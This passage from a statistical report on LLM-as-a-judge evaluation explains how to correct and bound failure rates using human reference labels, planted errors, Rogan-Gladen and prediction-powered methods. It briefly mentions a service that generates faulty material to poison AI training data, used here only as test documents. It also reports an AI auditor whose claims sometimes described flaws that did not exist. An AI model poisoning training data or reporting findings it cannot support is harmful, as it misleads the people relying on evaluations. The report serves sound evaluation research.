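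Checking that the annotator and the people report about the same failure rate isn't enough, as Zhang and colleagues' study also shows. They collected text and code from Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty material to spoil AI training data. Three researchers checked 322 of these documents for false facts, broken logic, and nonexistent or misused software functions. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.92, and by majority vote they labelled 219 documents (68.0%) as defective.

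Six language models then labelled the documents using the same definitions, examples and rules. The counts of misses and false alarms in the table are estimated from the published rates and kappas. DeepSeek-V3.2 returned labels for only 261 documents, which is too little information to estimate its counts.

| Annotator | Reported defect rate | Kappa with human labels | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
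| Kimi-K2 | 59.6% | 0.57 | 46 | 19 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.0% | 0.56 | 40 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 0.48 | 43 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.3% | 0.39 | unknown | unknown |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 0.31 | 21 | 65 |
| GLM-4-32B | 38.2% | 0.16 | 121 | 25 |

The rates from MiniMax-M2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 all fell within the 95% confidence interval of the human rate (62.7% to 72.9%), but the models' labels differed from the human labels on individual documents. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, missed about 43 defective documents and wrongly flagged about 32 sound ones, so most of its errors cancelled out in its overall rate.

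Choosing the annotator whose rate was closest to the human rate would also have meant choosing DeepSeek-V3.2, which had only the fourth-highest kappa. Kimi-K2 had the highest kappa, although its rate was outside the interval. The team therefore has to match each of the annotator's labels to the human label for the same output, then count misses and false alarms separately.

The gap between 0.57 and 0.92 is slightly imprecise because 0.57 compares a model with the majority label, while 0.92 compares three individuals. The researchers also did not tune the prompt, and stronger models might do better. All six models flagged broken logic and misused functions less often than the people did. Zhang and colleagues point out that finding these defects requires reading the whole document, while a model can check a false fact or an invented function from the passage where it appears.

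### Testing sensitivity with planted errors

Because natural misses take so much work to find, teams also test annotators by planting known errors in sound outputs, mixing these with unaltered outputs, and counting how many of the errors the annotator catches.

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this kind in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They used GPT-4 Turbo to alter answers in 22 ways, such as changing a number or reversing a fact, and people checked the results. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 516 had changes that should not have affected the score. On average, the five models they tested failed to detect the drop in quality in more than half of the cases.

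The harmless changes were essential because they showed that Llama 3 70B, when given a correct reference answer, marked down almost everything. It gave full marks to only 13% of the harmlessly altered answers. It also gave full marks to only 1% of the answers with planted factual errors, a result that would have looked excellent on its own.

The models in that study are now old. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a stricter test in November 2026. They trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw, such as treating a known risk factor as protective. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times by requesting predictions, without being told which had planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the list of flaws and the rules for judging the results before the audits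 began.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24. It found the flaw in 23 of those 24 cases (96%, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%). The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

It also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. Across the study, 60% of the reports that a program could check failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small features of the models, but 15% of all checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find.

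Auditing a numerical model is very different from reading text, so the 96% is weak evidence of how many false claims an annotator would catch. The design is still worth copying, especially the rules set in advance, the unaltered controls and the decision not to count repeated runs as separate evidence.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. The flaws Liu and Yang planted were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. A planted error may also clash with the surrounding text, whereas a model that has learned something false usually writes the rest of its answer to be consistent with it.

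Shared error widens the gap between the annotator's sensitivity to planted mistakes and its sensitivity to real ones. In the running example, the annotator catches 90% of false claims that don't rest on the shared belief. A team that planted only such claims would measure a sensitivity of 90%, but the annotator catches 48% of the evaluated model's own false claims. The team would do better to plant mistakes the evaluated model has made, such as its wrong answers to questions with known answers.

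Planted errors can also be harder than natural ones if they are very subtle. Missing many obvious planted errors is strong evidence that an annotator is unreliable, but catching them all is only weak evidence that it will catch natural ones.

### When people cannot judge the output

People may hold the same false belief as both models. If the evaluated model repeats a popular medical myth, for example, the annotator and all the labellers could mark it as correct, and the labels would show perfect agreement. The team can reduce this risk by giving labellers reliable sources and requiring them to cite the passage that supports each factual claim. It can also plant errors among the outputs they label to estimate how many they miss.

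Some outputs are too long or technical for anyone available to judge as a whole. For these, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people rule only on specific claims of error. One model answers a question and another, the critic, looks for a mistake, such as a step in a proof that doesn't follow. The critic has to supply evidence that a person can check without understanding the whole answer. It can also object that the question is ambiguous or that the answer leaves out too much to be verified.

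Marro and colleagues accept an answer if no critic successfully objects to it, but they make clear that this doesn't prove the answer correct. An answer that survives criticism therefore can't be used as a reference negative, although a confirmed error is a reference positive. If people confirm errors in 70 of 1,000 outputs, the failure rate is at least 7%, and its upper limit is unknown.

If the critics share the evaluated model's mistake, none of them will object to it. Marro and colleagues tested a version on mathematics with eight models, in which other models also voted on each objection and people saw only the cases where the vote was split. A team worried about shared error should also have people check some of the unanimous votes. The method also needs errors that someone can demonstrate, so it is less suitable for judging whether an answer is tactful or a summary is balanced.

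### Google's guidance

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM annotators (described in Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). The guidance recommends running the annotator several times on the same output to see whether its scores change, comparing its labels with human experts' labels, and using at least two different models.

The advice on expert labels agrees with the approach here. Google warns that a lenient annotator can appear accurate when most outputs are sound, and it recommends measures that correct for chance agreement. But Lagonsin's account includes no sample size or rule for drawing unflagged outputs. Without enough unflagged outputs in the sample, a chance-corrected score can't show how many failures the annotator misses.

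Repeated runs can expose an unclear prompt, but not a mistake that the annotator makes every time. Google also suggests that consensus between models can help a team spot a decline in the quality of its evaluation without immediate human review. This works if the models start to disagree, but not if they all make the same mistake, as all nine of Kohli's models sometimes did.

Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 examples rated by people, which it describes as enough to cover some edge cases while keeping the labelling quick. If 10% of 50 outputs contain a failure, the set has only five positives. An annotator that caught all five could still have a sensitivity as low as 48% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). A set of this size is therefore useful for improving a prompt but too small for measuring how often the annotator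 misses failures.

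## Correcting the reported rate with the reference sample

Once people have labelled a reference sample, the team can estimate how often the annotator misses failures and how often it raises false alarms, and use those figures to correct the reported rate. The two common correction methods work if the labelled outputs come from the model being measured, but can make the rate less accurate if they come from a different model.

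### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the older method in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and flag some healthy people. It rearranges the formula used earlier for attack success rates, which adds up the flagged column of the two-by-two table:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

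flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first version of the running example, the annotator flagged 12.5% of outputs with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The formula gives 0.075 / 0.75 = 10%, which is the true rate.

The denominator is Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is the chance that the annotator flags a failure minus the chance that it flags a sound output. A perfect annotator has a J of 1. An annotator with a J of 0 flags failures and sound outputs at the same rate, so its flags don't help distinguish them.

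Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. If the flagged rate is one percentage point too high by chance, the corrected rate is 1.3 points too high when J is 0.75, 2.3 points when J is 0.43, and 10 points when J is 0.1. J is also an estimate, and when it is close to zero, a few labels can change the result completely.

When the true failure rate is 10%, a one-point error in estimated specificity moves the corrected rate nine times as far as a one-point error in estimated sensitivity, because there are nine times as many sound outputs as failures.

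The corrected rate needs a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the reference sample as well as in the annotated outputs. Lee and colleagues use this approximate variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + π² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the fraction of the n annotated outputs that the model flagged, π is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and faulty outputs in the reference sample. Having the model annotate more outputs shrinks only the first term, while the other two shrink only if people label more outputs for the reference sample.

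Lee and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. They used a random 10% of the votes as the reference sample and GPT-4.1-mini as the annotator. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. In their simulations, intervals that ignored the annotator's errors almost never contained the true value.

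### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the second method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It does not estimate sensitivity or specificity. It takes the annotator's rate on all the outputs and adds the average difference between the human and annotator labels on the reference sample:

corrected rate = annotator's rate + average of (human label − annotator label)

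Each label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the reference label minus the annotator's label is +1 for a miss and −1 for a false alarm. In the shared-belief version of the running example, the annotator flags 9.3% of outputs. A random reference sample of 600 would contain about 31 misses and 27 false alarms. The differences sum to 4, and 4 in 600 is about 0.7 percentage points. Adding this to 9.3% gives a corrected rate of 10%.

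Prediction-powered inference needs a reference sample with the same mix of failures and sound outputs as the full set, which random sampling provides on average. The Rogan-Gladen correction needs only the sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the reference sample as in the full set, so the sample can contain a much larger share of failures.

Suppose the team builds a reference sample in which half of the 600 outputs contain a false claim, and the annotator's sensitivity and specificity are still 48% and 95%. The annotator would flag 26.5% of the sample, 23.5 points below the human rate of 50%. Unless the team weighted the outputs to match the full set, prediction-powered inference would add those 23.5 points to the reported 9.3% and give 32.8%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 10%.

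This flexibility comes with less precision. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the human labels only to estimate the annotator's error rates, even though labels from a random sample also provide a direct estimate of the failure rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large random samples, prediction-powered inference always has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the annotator is perfect.

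They also studied a tuned version of prediction-powered inference:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (annotator's rate on all outputs − annotator's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ falls towards zero as J does, so a poor annotator has little influence. Chen and colleagues showed that for yes-or-no labels, no other standard method has a lower variance in large samples.

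The next table applies these formulas to a case where the annotator labels 100,000 outputs, people label a separate random sample of 600, and the true rate is 10%.

| Method | 95% interval, no shared belief | 95% interval, shared belief |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 7.6% to 12.4% | 7.6% to 12.4% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 7.4% to 12.6% | 5.1% to 14.9% |
| Prediction-powered | 8.0% to 12.0% | 7.5% to 12.5% |
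| Prediction-powered, tuned | 8.2% to 11.8% | 7.8% to 12.2% |

With the shared belief, the Rogan-Gladen interval is twice as wide as the one from the 600 human labels alone. The tuned method does only slightly better than the human labels, so the 100,000 annotations add very little.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models. Their annotators, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values from 0.14 to 0.46, and people's votes on a random 10% of comparisons were the reference sample. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method and 76 to 96 points with Rogan-Gladen. A simple interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have been about 25 points wide, so the models' annotations seem to have added almost no precision.

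### Borrowing error rates from another model

Labelling a new sample for every model is expensive. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan-Gladen correction can reuse an annotator's error rates, measured once, if the annotator's behaviour depends only on whether an output is sound or faulty. Shared error breaks that condition because the annotator's sensitivity then depends on which model made the mistakes.

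In the running example, correcting the flagged rate of 9.3% with the borrowed sensitivity of 80% gives 0.043 / 0.75 = 5.7%. Using the actual sensitivity for this model, 48%, gives the true rate, 0.043 / 0.43 = 10%. Prediction-powered inference would also underestimate the rate. If the borrowed sample had the same failure rate, it would contain 20 misses and 45 false alarms per 1,000 outputs, and correcting for these would lower the estimate from 9.3% to 6.8%.

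Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derived the size of this error for the Rogan-Gladen correction. In this report's terms, it is

error = [true rate × (actual − borrowed sensitivity) − (1 − true rate) × (actual − borrowed specificity)] / borrowed J

In the running example, this is 0.10 × (0.48 − 0.80) / 0.75, or −4.3 points. A much smaller change in specificity can also bias the corrected rate. If the borrowed sensitivity were right but the annotator's specificity on the new model were 93% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 2.4 points too high.

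Comparisons between models are especially vulnerable. When the correction uses one set of error rates for both models, it divides the difference between their flagged rates by J. In the running example, the two equally unreliable models had flagged rates of 9.3% and 13.5%. Using the borrowed sensitivity for both gives 5.7% and 11.3%, which widens a false difference of 4.2 points to 5.6.

Fiedler simulated this situation with two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. One set of simulations varied the annotator's J while keeping the gap between its J on the two models at 0.05. Even at moderate values of J, the 95% intervals from a shared Rogan-Gladen correction contained the true difference less than 95% of the time. The other set fixed J on the first model at 0.3 and varied the gap. By the time the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than no correction. In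 both sets, the intervals from tuned prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model contained the true difference close to 95% of the time.

It stayed there because each model had its own labels. Fiedler proved that adapting prediction-powered inference to reuse another model's labels without bias turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction, with the same sensitivity to a small J.

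### A comparison whose sign was reversed

Fiedler also tested the methods on Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The annotators, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler treats a correct answer as the positive, but in the figures here the positive is a wrong answer, which swaps sensitivity and specificity but leaves J unchanged.

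| Subject | Annotator | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.07) |
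| Law | Gemma 4 | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.09 (−0.21 to 0.03) |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.04) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 | 0.37 | 0.43 | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.05) |

Gemma 4 was much worse at judging Gemma 3's biology answers than at judging Qwen's, but the table doesn't show that this is because the two Gemma models are related and make the same mistakes. Mistral Large, which is unrelated to either, has nearly the same gap in biology and a larger gap than Gemma 4 in mathematics and engineering.

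The separate error rates also suggest a cause other than shared error, because shared error should mainly produce misses and most of the biology gap came from false alarms. Both annotators wrongly flagged about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers, compared with 1% to 3% of Qwen's. Something about Gemma 3's written reasoning, such as a missing step, may have led both annotators to reject those answers. Gemma 4's sensitivity was also 12 points lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, which would fit shared error but could be due to chance.

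Whatever the cause, borrowing error rates worked very badly in biology. Gemma 3 actually had the lower failure rate, by 4.8 points. This table gives the results with Mistral Large as the annotator. The estimates are medians from repeated resampling, so the differences don't always exactly equal one rate minus the other.

| Method | Failure rate, Gemma 3 | Failure rate, Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5, in points (95% interval) |
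|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 23.4% | 28.2% | −4.8 |
| No correction | 30.1% | 17.4% | +12.7 (+7.9 to +17.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 75.6% | 42.3% | +33.0 (+19.4 to +49.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 42.5% | 42.3% | +0.2 (−52.8 to +63.5) |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate labels | 19.3% | 34.2% | −14.9 (−23.7 to −5.9) |

The uncorrected labels already gave a difference in the wrong direction, and the shared correction more than doubled the error while giving an interval far from zero. With Gemma 4 as the annotator, the shared correction increased the difference from 11.5 to 21.8 points, both in the wrong direction.

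Using separate error rates for each model did not fix the Rogan-Gladen correction. On Gemma 3, J was only 0.09, so the interval covered almost every possible result. Qwen's corrected rate was still 14 points too high. Given the error rates for Qwen, Mistral Large should have flagged about 12% of Qwen's test answers, but it flagged 17.4%. The correction divided that five-point gap by a J of 0.38, which produced the 14-point error.

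Tuned prediction-powered inference got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler concludes that when J is this low, a team should treat every estimate with caution instead of searching for the method that gives the best-looking result.

A shared correction can create a false difference between models even when the interval for the difference in J includes zero, as it did for both annotators on the mathematics questions. The two models' true failure rates on those questions were within 0.3 points of each other, but the correction made Gemma 3 look 8.9 points worse with Mistral Large as the annotator and 5.7 points worse with Gemma 4. Neither of those intervals included zero. By Fiedler's formula, about five of the seven points of error in Gemma 3's rate under Mistral Large came from the borrowed error rates.

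### When the corrected rate falls below zero

The Rogan-Gladen correction gives a negative rate whenever the flagged rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026), which studied how often language models recommend products, businesses or films that are not in a given catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 annotated the recommendations by comparing each title with eight possible matches from the catalogue, and Ravikumar checked its labels against 201 human labels.

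Only 43 of those labels were for MovieLens, the film catalogue, and three of the 43 titles were missing from it. The published figures imply that the annotator correctly flagged all three and wrongly flagged one of the other 40. That gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 97.5%, which lead to the following corrected rates.

| Evaluated model | Flagged rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
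| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | −0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | −1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | −1.9% |

The negative rates come from the single false alarm in 40, not from a small J, since J is almost perfect here. Ravikumar attributes them to having only three labelled hallucinations. That is too few to estimate sensitivity, but sensitivity appears only in the denominator and can't make these rates negative. A 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.1% to 13%, which is far too wide for correcting rates of 1% or 2%. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within half a point would take roughly 3,700 labelled titles that are in the catalogue.

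Ravikumar sensibly kept the uncorrected rates as the main result. Replacing a negative corrected estimate with zero would suggest that the model never recommended a film outside the catalogue, when the data show only that the rate is low. It is better to report the interval, with zero as its lower limit.

The study also shows that errors that cancel at one failure rate may not cancel at another. Ravikumar selected Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its small net bias, the difference between its overall rate and the human rate. Across the three catalogues it missed 8 hallucinations and raised 16 false alarms, so its reported hallucination rate was only four points too high. But 36% of the titles in that sample were hallucinations. If the same error rates applied to a set with 10% hallucinations, the annotator would flag about 20%.

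### How many human labels an annotator can save

If correcting an annotator requires human labels, the team might do just as well estimating the failure rate from those labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an annotator no more accurate than the evaluated model can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it annotates.

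The theorem applies when the labels are yes-or-no, the reference sample is random and the method's estimates are correct on average. An annotator is "no more accurate" than the evaluated model if it agrees with the human labels on at least half of the outputs, but on no more than the share that the evaluated model gets right.

The limit depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and annotator labels. Using the annotator is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by

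1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues showed that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 under the condition above, which gives the factor of two.

Suppose the evaluated model fails on 1% of outputs, and the annotator catches every failure but also flags an equal number of sound outputs. The annotator agrees with the human labels 99% of the time, so it makes as many errors as the evaluated model.

Half of the annotator's flags are wrong. Without the annotator's label, the variance of the human label is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. Among the 2% of outputs that the annotator flags, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The remaining variance is therefore 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, about half of the original, so a given precision takes about half as many human labels. Dorner and colleagues checked every other combination of error rates that meets the condition and found none that reduces the number of human labels by more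 than half.

In their tests on existing benchmarks, savings were usually well below this limit. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time graded answers from the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

The limit is looser for an annotator that makes fewer errors than the evaluated model. It is a factor of four if the annotator makes half as many errors, and 20 if it makes a tenth as many. An annotator can make fewer errors when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a team has enough data to train a specialised annotator. The theorem also doesn't cover reference samples that include extra outputs from suspicious groups, although Dorner and colleagues found that when they divided questions by subject, the saving within a subject rarely exceeded a factor of two.

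The theorem doesn't cover borrowed error rates either. Reusing them is appealing because a team that knew the annotator's sensitivity and specificity on a new model would need no new labels. But without labels from the new model, the team can't tell whether the borrowed rates still hold.

The shared-belief annotator in the running example just misses the theorem's condition because it agrees with the human labels on 90.3% of outputs, while the evaluated model gets 90% right. Its correlation with the human labels is so low that the factor can be at most 1.25, which makes 600 human labels worth about 750. Without the shared belief, the factor would be 1.86 and the same labels would be worth about 1,100.

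The Rogan-Gladen correction often does worse than the human labels alone. According to a formula derived by Lee and colleagues, if the annotator has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the correction improves on the human labels only when the failure rate is between 17% and 83%. With both at 95%, the range is 6% to 94%. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven annotators they tested was accurate enough for the correction to help at any win rate, but on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

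The same issue arises when a team wants to show that a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into the flagged rate it would produce, then lower that cutoff to allow for chance and for uncertainty in the annotator's error rates. If the limit in the running example is 13%, a model exactly at the limit would have a flagged rate of 0.05 + 0.43 × 0.13, or 10.6%. With the 600 reference labels used earlier, the allowance for uncertainty lowers the cutoff to 8.7%, so a flagged rate of 9.3% does not pass. The model would have passed on the 600 human labels alone, because they show a failure rate of 10% and their cutoff is 10.7%.

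In their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers, Feng and colleagues found that the annotator-based test could do considerably better than human labels alone, but only when the annotator was accurate enough. They also warn against choosing the annotator with the same labels used for the test, since the annotator that scores best on those labels may do so partly by chance.

### What to report

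Fiedler recommends that a report state whether the rate has been corrected, by which method, and whether the error rates came from the model being evaluated. The report should give sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each evaluated model, with intervals. A comparison between models should also include the difference in J. If the models answered the same questions, the team should keep each pair of answers together when calculating the interval, because some questions are harder for both.

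The interval for the corrected rate has to include uncertainty from the reference sample. In the running example, an interval based only on the 100,000 annotations would run from 9.1% to 9.5% and exclude the true rate of 10%.

A complete entry for that example would contain the following.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected rate | 9.3% of 100,000 outputs |
| Reference sample | 600 random outputs from the same version of the model, 60 with a false claim |
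| Sensitivity | 48% (36% to 61%) |
| Specificity | 95% (93% to 97%) |
| Youden's J | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Method | Tuned prediction-powered inference, with no borrowed labels |
| Corrected rate | 10.0% (7.8% to 12.2%) |
| Rate from human labels alone | 10.0% (7.6% to 12.4%) |

The last row shows how little the annotator added to the human labels. If J is low or differs greatly between models, Fiedler advises a weaker claim, such as that the data can't establish which model fails less often.

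## Bounding the rate when the annotator's errors are only partly known

Correcting a reported rate requires a good estimate of the annotator's sensitivity and specificity on the current model's outputs. A team without that estimate may still have good reason to think that the annotator catches at least, for example, 40% of failures. A minimum like this limits what the true rate could be, although it is too weak for a correction.

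### Why labels alone fit any failure rate

Without outside information of this sort, language models' labels do not bound the failure rate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this for any number of models whose errors may depend on each other in any way.

Suppose several models label every output. Each output then has a pattern of labels, such as "flagged by the first and third models only". Let θ be the true failure rate and p the share of all outputs with a particular pattern. If q₁ is the share of faulty outputs with that pattern and q₀ the share of sound ones, then

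p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × q₀

The team can observe p but not θ, q₁ or q₀. If the pattern is equally common among faulty and sound outputs, then q₁ and q₀ both equal p, and the right-hand side becomes

θ × p + (1 − θ) × p = p

This holds for every θ from 0 to 100%, and the same argument works for all the patterns at once.

In this scenario the labels are unrelated to which outputs are faulty. The models might still agree closely, for example because they all flag answers with an uncertain tone. Assuming that the models flag faulty outputs at least as often as sound ones doesn't help, because they could still flag both equally often. The result also means that if a method always gives a single interval, and that interval contains the true rate of faulty outputs at least 95% of the time whatever the models' errors, then the interval must run from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

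More labels of the same kind don't help either. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found a similar limit for annotators that choose the better of two answers. They tried to separate the quality of the answers from the annotator's bias toward elaborate ones. In all 48 sets of comparisons, every strength of bias they tested fitted the data equally well, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

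One way to isolate an annotator's preference for style is to write each answer in a short and an elaborate version with the same content. A consistent preference for one version must then come from the style. The outside information here is that the content is equal. This method wouldn't reveal a shared false belief, because an annotator that holds the belief could accept the false claim in both versions.

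### Bounds from a minimum sensitivity and specificity

If the annotator's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, Chen and colleagues show that

(flagged rate + b − 1) / b ≤ true rate ≤ flagged rate / a

with the ends cut off at 0 and 100%. The upper limit holds because the annotator flags at least a share a of the faulty outputs, so the flagged rate can't be less than a times the true rate. For the lower limit, the annotator can at most flag every faulty output and a share 1 − b of the sound ones:

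flagged rate ≤ true rate + (1 − b) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the left-hand side of the bounds.

In the running example, the annotator flags 9.3% of outputs. With a = 0.40 and b = 0.93, the limits are

lower = (0.093 + 0.93 − 1) / 0.93 = 2.5%

upper = 0.093 / 0.40 = 23.3%

Each limit corresponds to a possible set of 1,000 outputs. At the lower limit, the outputs contain about 25 false claims, the annotator catches them all, and the other 68 flags are false alarms. At the upper limit, there are about 233 false claims, of which the annotator catches 93, with no false alarms. The annotator's labels are consistent with both of these cases and with the real one, which has 100 false claims. If the flagged rate were below 7%, the lower limit would be zero, so the team couldn't rule out that the model never makes a false claim.

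The minimum sensitivity has to hold for the evaluated model's mistakes. In the running example, the annotator catches 20% of the false claims that rest on the shared belief and 90% of the others. If the team can show that at most 70% of the model's false claims rest on that belief, the sensitivity is at least 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 90% = 41%, which supports a minimum of a = 0.40. If the team can't show a limit on that share, it can only assume a sensitivity of at least 20%, and the upper limit on the rate rises to 46.5%.

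Using the test set's sensitivity of 80% would lower the upper limit to 11.6%. This is still above the true rate of 10%, but only because of the 45 false alarms. Without them, the annotator would flag 4.8% of outputs and the upper limit would be 6.0%, below the true rate.

### What narrows the range

Better minimums narrow the range, but maximums matter too.

| What the team knows | Range for the true rate |
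|---|---|
| Sensitivity at least 40%, specificity at least 93% | 2.5% to 23.3% |
| Sensitivity at least 48%, specificity at least 93% | 2.5% to 19.4% |
| Sensitivity at least 40%, specificity at least 95% | 4.5% to 23.3% |
| Sensitivity at least 48%, specificity at least 95% | 4.5% to 19.4% |
| Sensitivity 40% to 60%, specificity 93% to 97% | 4.3% to 17.0% |
| Sensitivity exactly 48%, specificity exactly 95% | 10% |

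A higher minimum sensitivity lowers the upper limit, and a higher minimum specificity raises the lower limit. The fourth row uses the annotator's true sensitivity and specificity as the minimums, but the range is still 15 points wide because the minimums also allow for higher values.

People can also narrow the range by reading samples of the flagged and unflagged outputs. If at least 40% of the flagged outputs are faulty, the true rate is at least 0.40 × 9.3% = 3.7%. If at least 92% of the unflagged outputs are sound, the true rate is at most 100% − 0.92 × 90.7% = 16.6%. The same calculation works for other groups, such as outputs that three trusted models all flag. Chen and colleagues advise choosing the groups before looking at the main data, or allowing for the number of groups tried, since the group that gives the narrowest range may do so by chance.

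If the annotator labels each output several times, the distribution of flags across outputs is more informative than the average. In a simulation with five labels per output, 56.8% of labels were flags. Chen and colleagues assumed that faulty outputs are flagged on at least 70% of runs on average, and sound ones on at most 30%. Under that assumption, the average alone places the true rate between 38.3% and 81.2%. The distribution rules out a rate of 80%, because even the 80% of outputs with the most flags were flagged on only 69% of runs on average, below the assumed 70%. The same reasoning at both ends narrowed the range to 47.9% to 78.4%, which contains the true rate of 65%.

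A team that uses several models should store each model's label, not just how many models flagged the output. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 chatbot responses, of which experts judged 65.0% toxic.

| Annotator | Flagged rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
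| Claude 2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6% to 78.9% |

The true rate has to lie in all three ranges, but GPT-4's range is inside the other two, so the weaker models did not narrow it further. A fuller calculation with every combination of labels gave the same result. When Chen and colleagues used lower confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity, the range widened to 46.8% to 74.4%. If they had kept only the number of flags for each response, the original range would have been 34.8% to 73.1%. They had only these counts for another 28,194 responses, and the upper limit for those was 100%.

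All the ranges for the 1,000 responses had to contain the true rate of 65%, because the sensitivities and specificities came from those same responses. The example therefore doesn't test the method, but it shows how wide the ranges can be even with fairly good annotators. The bounds assume that every response has one true label, so ambiguous cases would widen them further.

### Methods that give narrower answers

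Several methods give a single estimate or a much narrower interval, in return for stronger assumptions about the annotator's errors.

When one language model labels each output several times, we can fit a latent-class model to the labels. This treats the outputs as a mixture of two hidden groups, faulty and sound, and finds the failure rate and annotator's error rates that best fit the labels. The usual version assumes that repeated labels of an output are independent given whether the output is faulty.

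*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested this assumption with 52,500 labels from seven open-weight models. Each model judged whether 250 answers matched their reference answers, ten times under each of three prompts. The answers came from two human-labelled datasets, giving 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The study treats a correct answer as the positive, so its "false acceptance rate" is what this report calls the miss rate.

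The repeated labels were far from independent. On the dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten labels were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, by the formula Kohli used for effective votes. When an annotator repeats the same label all ten times for most answers, the usual model treats this consistency as accuracy. Its 95% intervals for the miss rate missed the true value in all 42 combinations. It also underestimated the sum of the miss and false-alarm rates every time, by a median of 31 percentage points.

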